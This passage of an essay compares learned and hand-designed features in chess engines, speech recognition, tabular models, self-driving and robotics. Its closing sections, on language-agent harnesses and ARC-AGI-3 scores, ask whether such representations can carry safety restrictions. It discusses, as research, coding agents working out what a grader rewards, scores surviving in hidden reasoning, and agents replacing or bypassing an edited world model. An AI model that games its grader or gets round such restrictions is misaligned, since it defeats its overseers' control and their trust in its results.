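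Since both versions used the same kind of search, this is good evidence that the learned evaluation was better. Its lead over the old formula later grew to about 250 points, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. The developers deleted the old formula in 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives their reasons: it made up roughly a quarter of the code and added only about 2 Elo points. They had kept it partly because they hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it hadn't.

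The network's inputs are also a human design. In the original version, each input represents a combination such as "this king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". The Chessprogramming wiki gives the arithmetic. There are 64 squares for the king, and for each one there are ten kinds of other piece on 64 squares, plus one input left over from Japanese chess:

$$64 \times (64 \times 10 + 1) = 41{,}024.$$

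The network has one such set for each king. This encoding makes the network fast. Its first layer adds up a list of learned weights for every combination on the board. If the knight moves from f4 to e6, the program only has to subtract one list and add another:

$$h' = h - w_{\text{g1, knight f4}} + w_{\text{g1, knight e6}}.$$

Stockfish's developers have since put more chess knowledge into the inputs. In November 2025 they added threat inputs, which represent pairs of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. According to their description, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), the work took more than half a year and involved over 11,000 messages of discussion. One test measured a gain of about 14 Elo points. For version 19, they removed some redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns.

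The threat inputs use a concept that any chess player would recognise, but the network learns how much a threat is worth. In the formula the developers deleted, people chose both the concepts and how to combine them.

### Speech and tables

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* counts speech among the fields where built-in human knowledge lost, yet many speech recognisers still begin with a fixed calculation that people designed. Sound reaches a computer as thousands of measurements of air pressure per second. The program measures the strength of each frequency in short, overlapping stretches of sound, then groups the frequencies on the *mel scale*, which roughly follows human hearing. One common formula for converting a frequency $f$ in hertz is

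$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right).$$

The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 units on this scale, while the step from 4,000 to 4,100 covers only 24. The program therefore keeps finer detail at low frequencies, where people hear small differences best. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, originally took in 80 of these measurements every hundredth of a second. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, released in 2020, learned directly from raw sound, so the calculation is useful but not essential.

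People choose far more of the features when the data come in tables, such as hospital records or loan applications. A popular method for such data is *gradient boosting*, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. If the right answer is 10 and the trees so far predict 7, the next tree learns to add about 3.

These trees usually compare one column at a time with a threshold. Suppose loans become risky when debt exceeds 40% of income. A model with separate columns for debt and income needs many comparisons to approximate that rule, but only one if a person adds a column for debt divided by income. Creating such columns is called *feature engineering*.

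Learned features have made progress on tables, but without a clear victory like AlexNet's in vision. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously maintained benchmark, found boosted trees still competitive on practical datasets. Neural networks caught up when they were given more time and combined in ensembles. On smaller datasets, pretrained networks did best. These networks read the labelled rows together with a new row and predict its label without further training. Combining different kinds of model gave the best results overall. Pretrained networks have developed quickly since then. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists seven of them on the benchmark, as many as tree-based methods, so the 2025 ranking may understate what pretrained networks can do.

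With all of these methods, someone still has to decide what the columns are. The benchmark's maintainers also picked their datasets by hand, partly to avoid *leakage*, in which a column reveals the answer. A table for predicting cancer might include the date of a patient's first chemotherapy. A model that relied on this date would score well in testing but be useless for new patients. The designer can delete that column, but Edwards and Storkey's work on hiding gender showed that other columns may contain the same information.

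### Robots and cars

A traditional self-driving car turns its sensor data into a list of objects, with a position and speed for each. Separate programs then predict where the objects will go, plan a route and work the controls. In 2016, Nvidia researchers trained a network to go straight from camera images to steering commands. In the release notes for version 12 of its driving software, Tesla said that a single network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't specify which intermediate quantities the network still calculates.

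Other systems train all the stages together but keep recognisable intermediate steps. UniAD, a research system from 2023, detects and tracks road users, maps the road and predicts movements before it plans. The stages also pass learned activations to one another, so information about a pedestrian could still reach the planner even if a designer deleted that pedestrian from the readable list of road users.

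In robotics, Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) also combined learned and designed features. One network takes a camera image and an instruction in ordinary language and produces an action, with no hand-written list of objects. But people chose what an action consists of, which is a small movement and rotation of the robot's hand, how far to open the gripper, and whether to stop. End-to-end learning can therefore replace a designed description of the scene while people still design the description of the robot's movements.

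With an object list, designers can write rules about specific objects, such as keeping two metres away from every pedestrian. The list also allowed Delfosse and colleagues to hide the opponent's paddle from their Pong agent. A car that maps pixels directly to steering has no such list, so a rule about pedestrians needs a separate detector, just as the restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues needed one.

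### What a language agent gets to keep

A language model has no hand-written list of objects either. But when it works as an agent, it bases each decision on its *context*, which consists of text and other stored information. The harness assembles the context, so the harness's designers control part of the agent's working state.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, shows how much this can matter. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it uses its actions compared with people.

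In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on the benchmark. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. If each screen took 4,000 characters, the record would hold about 43 screens, and what the model saw on its third move would be gone by the 46th.

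OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises a long record, instead of dropping old material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a larger gain, in percentage points, with a newer model.

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on non-public games. The *Standard* harness lets any model carry forward notes it chooses. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long records. Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. These scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, so the rows below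 give a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning effort on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness.

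The harnesses differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model could still use. The model and the games were the same, and ARC Prize didn't add an object detector or a list of useful concepts, so the gap between the harnesses doesn't show that hand-designed features are better. People designed the memory, but Astra came up with its own features to store in it as it played. One of its notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn and the player's position, load and direction.

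The result is still awkward for anyone who wants to restrict an agent's state. People can read the notes in the Standard harness and could check or delete them between moves. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, and Astra scored 36 points higher with it at maximum effort. Part of that gap may come from training, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained. A model trained to rely on readable notes might lose far fewer points without its hidden reasoning. We can't tell from ARC Prize's comparison, since both harnesses ran the same finished model.

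To stop a coding agent from working out by trial and error what its grader rewards, a designer could have the harness delete each score before the next attempt, so that the agent has nothing to compare. If the agent keeps readable notes, the harness could also search them for copies of the score. If the agent's reasoning is preserved in a form the designer can't read, the score may survive there.

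Agents can also build part of the harness themselves. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Together these programs form a world model in ordinary code, which people could inspect and edit, as in Holtman's counterfactual planning. But an agent that can write its own world model can also replace the edited one, or plan without it.

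### The layers that remain

Across these fields, learning mostly replaced the concepts between the input and the decision. People still shape the material at either end.

| Field | What learning replaced | What people still design | Could it carry a safety restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Descriptions of patches | Labels and the form of the input | Only by hiding whole images or parts of them |
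| Go | Liberties, ladders and similar features (KataGo restored some) | The rules, the board layout and the score | Yes, within the game |
| Chess | The formula for judging positions | Combinations of pieces and squares | Yes, within the game |
| Speech | Much of the later processing | Often, the frequency measurements | Hardly, because a forbidden topic has no frequency of its own |
| Tables | Some of the engineered columns | The original columns | Yes, unless other columns reveal the same fact |
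| Robots and cars | Object lists, in some systems | The form of actions, and sometimes intermediate steps | Partly, through limits on movement or rules about listed objects |
| Language agents | Hand-written descriptions of the situation | Tools, memory and access to files | Partly, if the agent can't recover or reconstruct what the harness hides |

Go is the most encouraging case in the table. AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions, but its designers gave it the rules of the game as a complete world model. Its search covered only legal moves and their effects on the board. It couldn't produce a plan to alter the scoring code, because the model included neither the code nor the computer. The cleaning robot's hand-written model imposes the same kind of restriction, which didn't prevent AlphaGo Zero from reaching superhuman play.

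It worked because the rules of Go describe everything that matters to winning a game. A cleaning robot's designer has no such complete set of rules, so a robot that learns from experience may discover whatever the designer left out.

The gains from designed features in KataGo and Stockfish are limited evidence that a safety restriction would preserve performance. Their designers gave a network extra information and let it learn how to use it, while a safety restriction usually takes information away. How much this hurts performance depends on whether the task requires that information. A chess program can play just as well without information about the computer it runs on, but a coding agent often can't do its job without the test files and error messages that reveal how its work will be judged.
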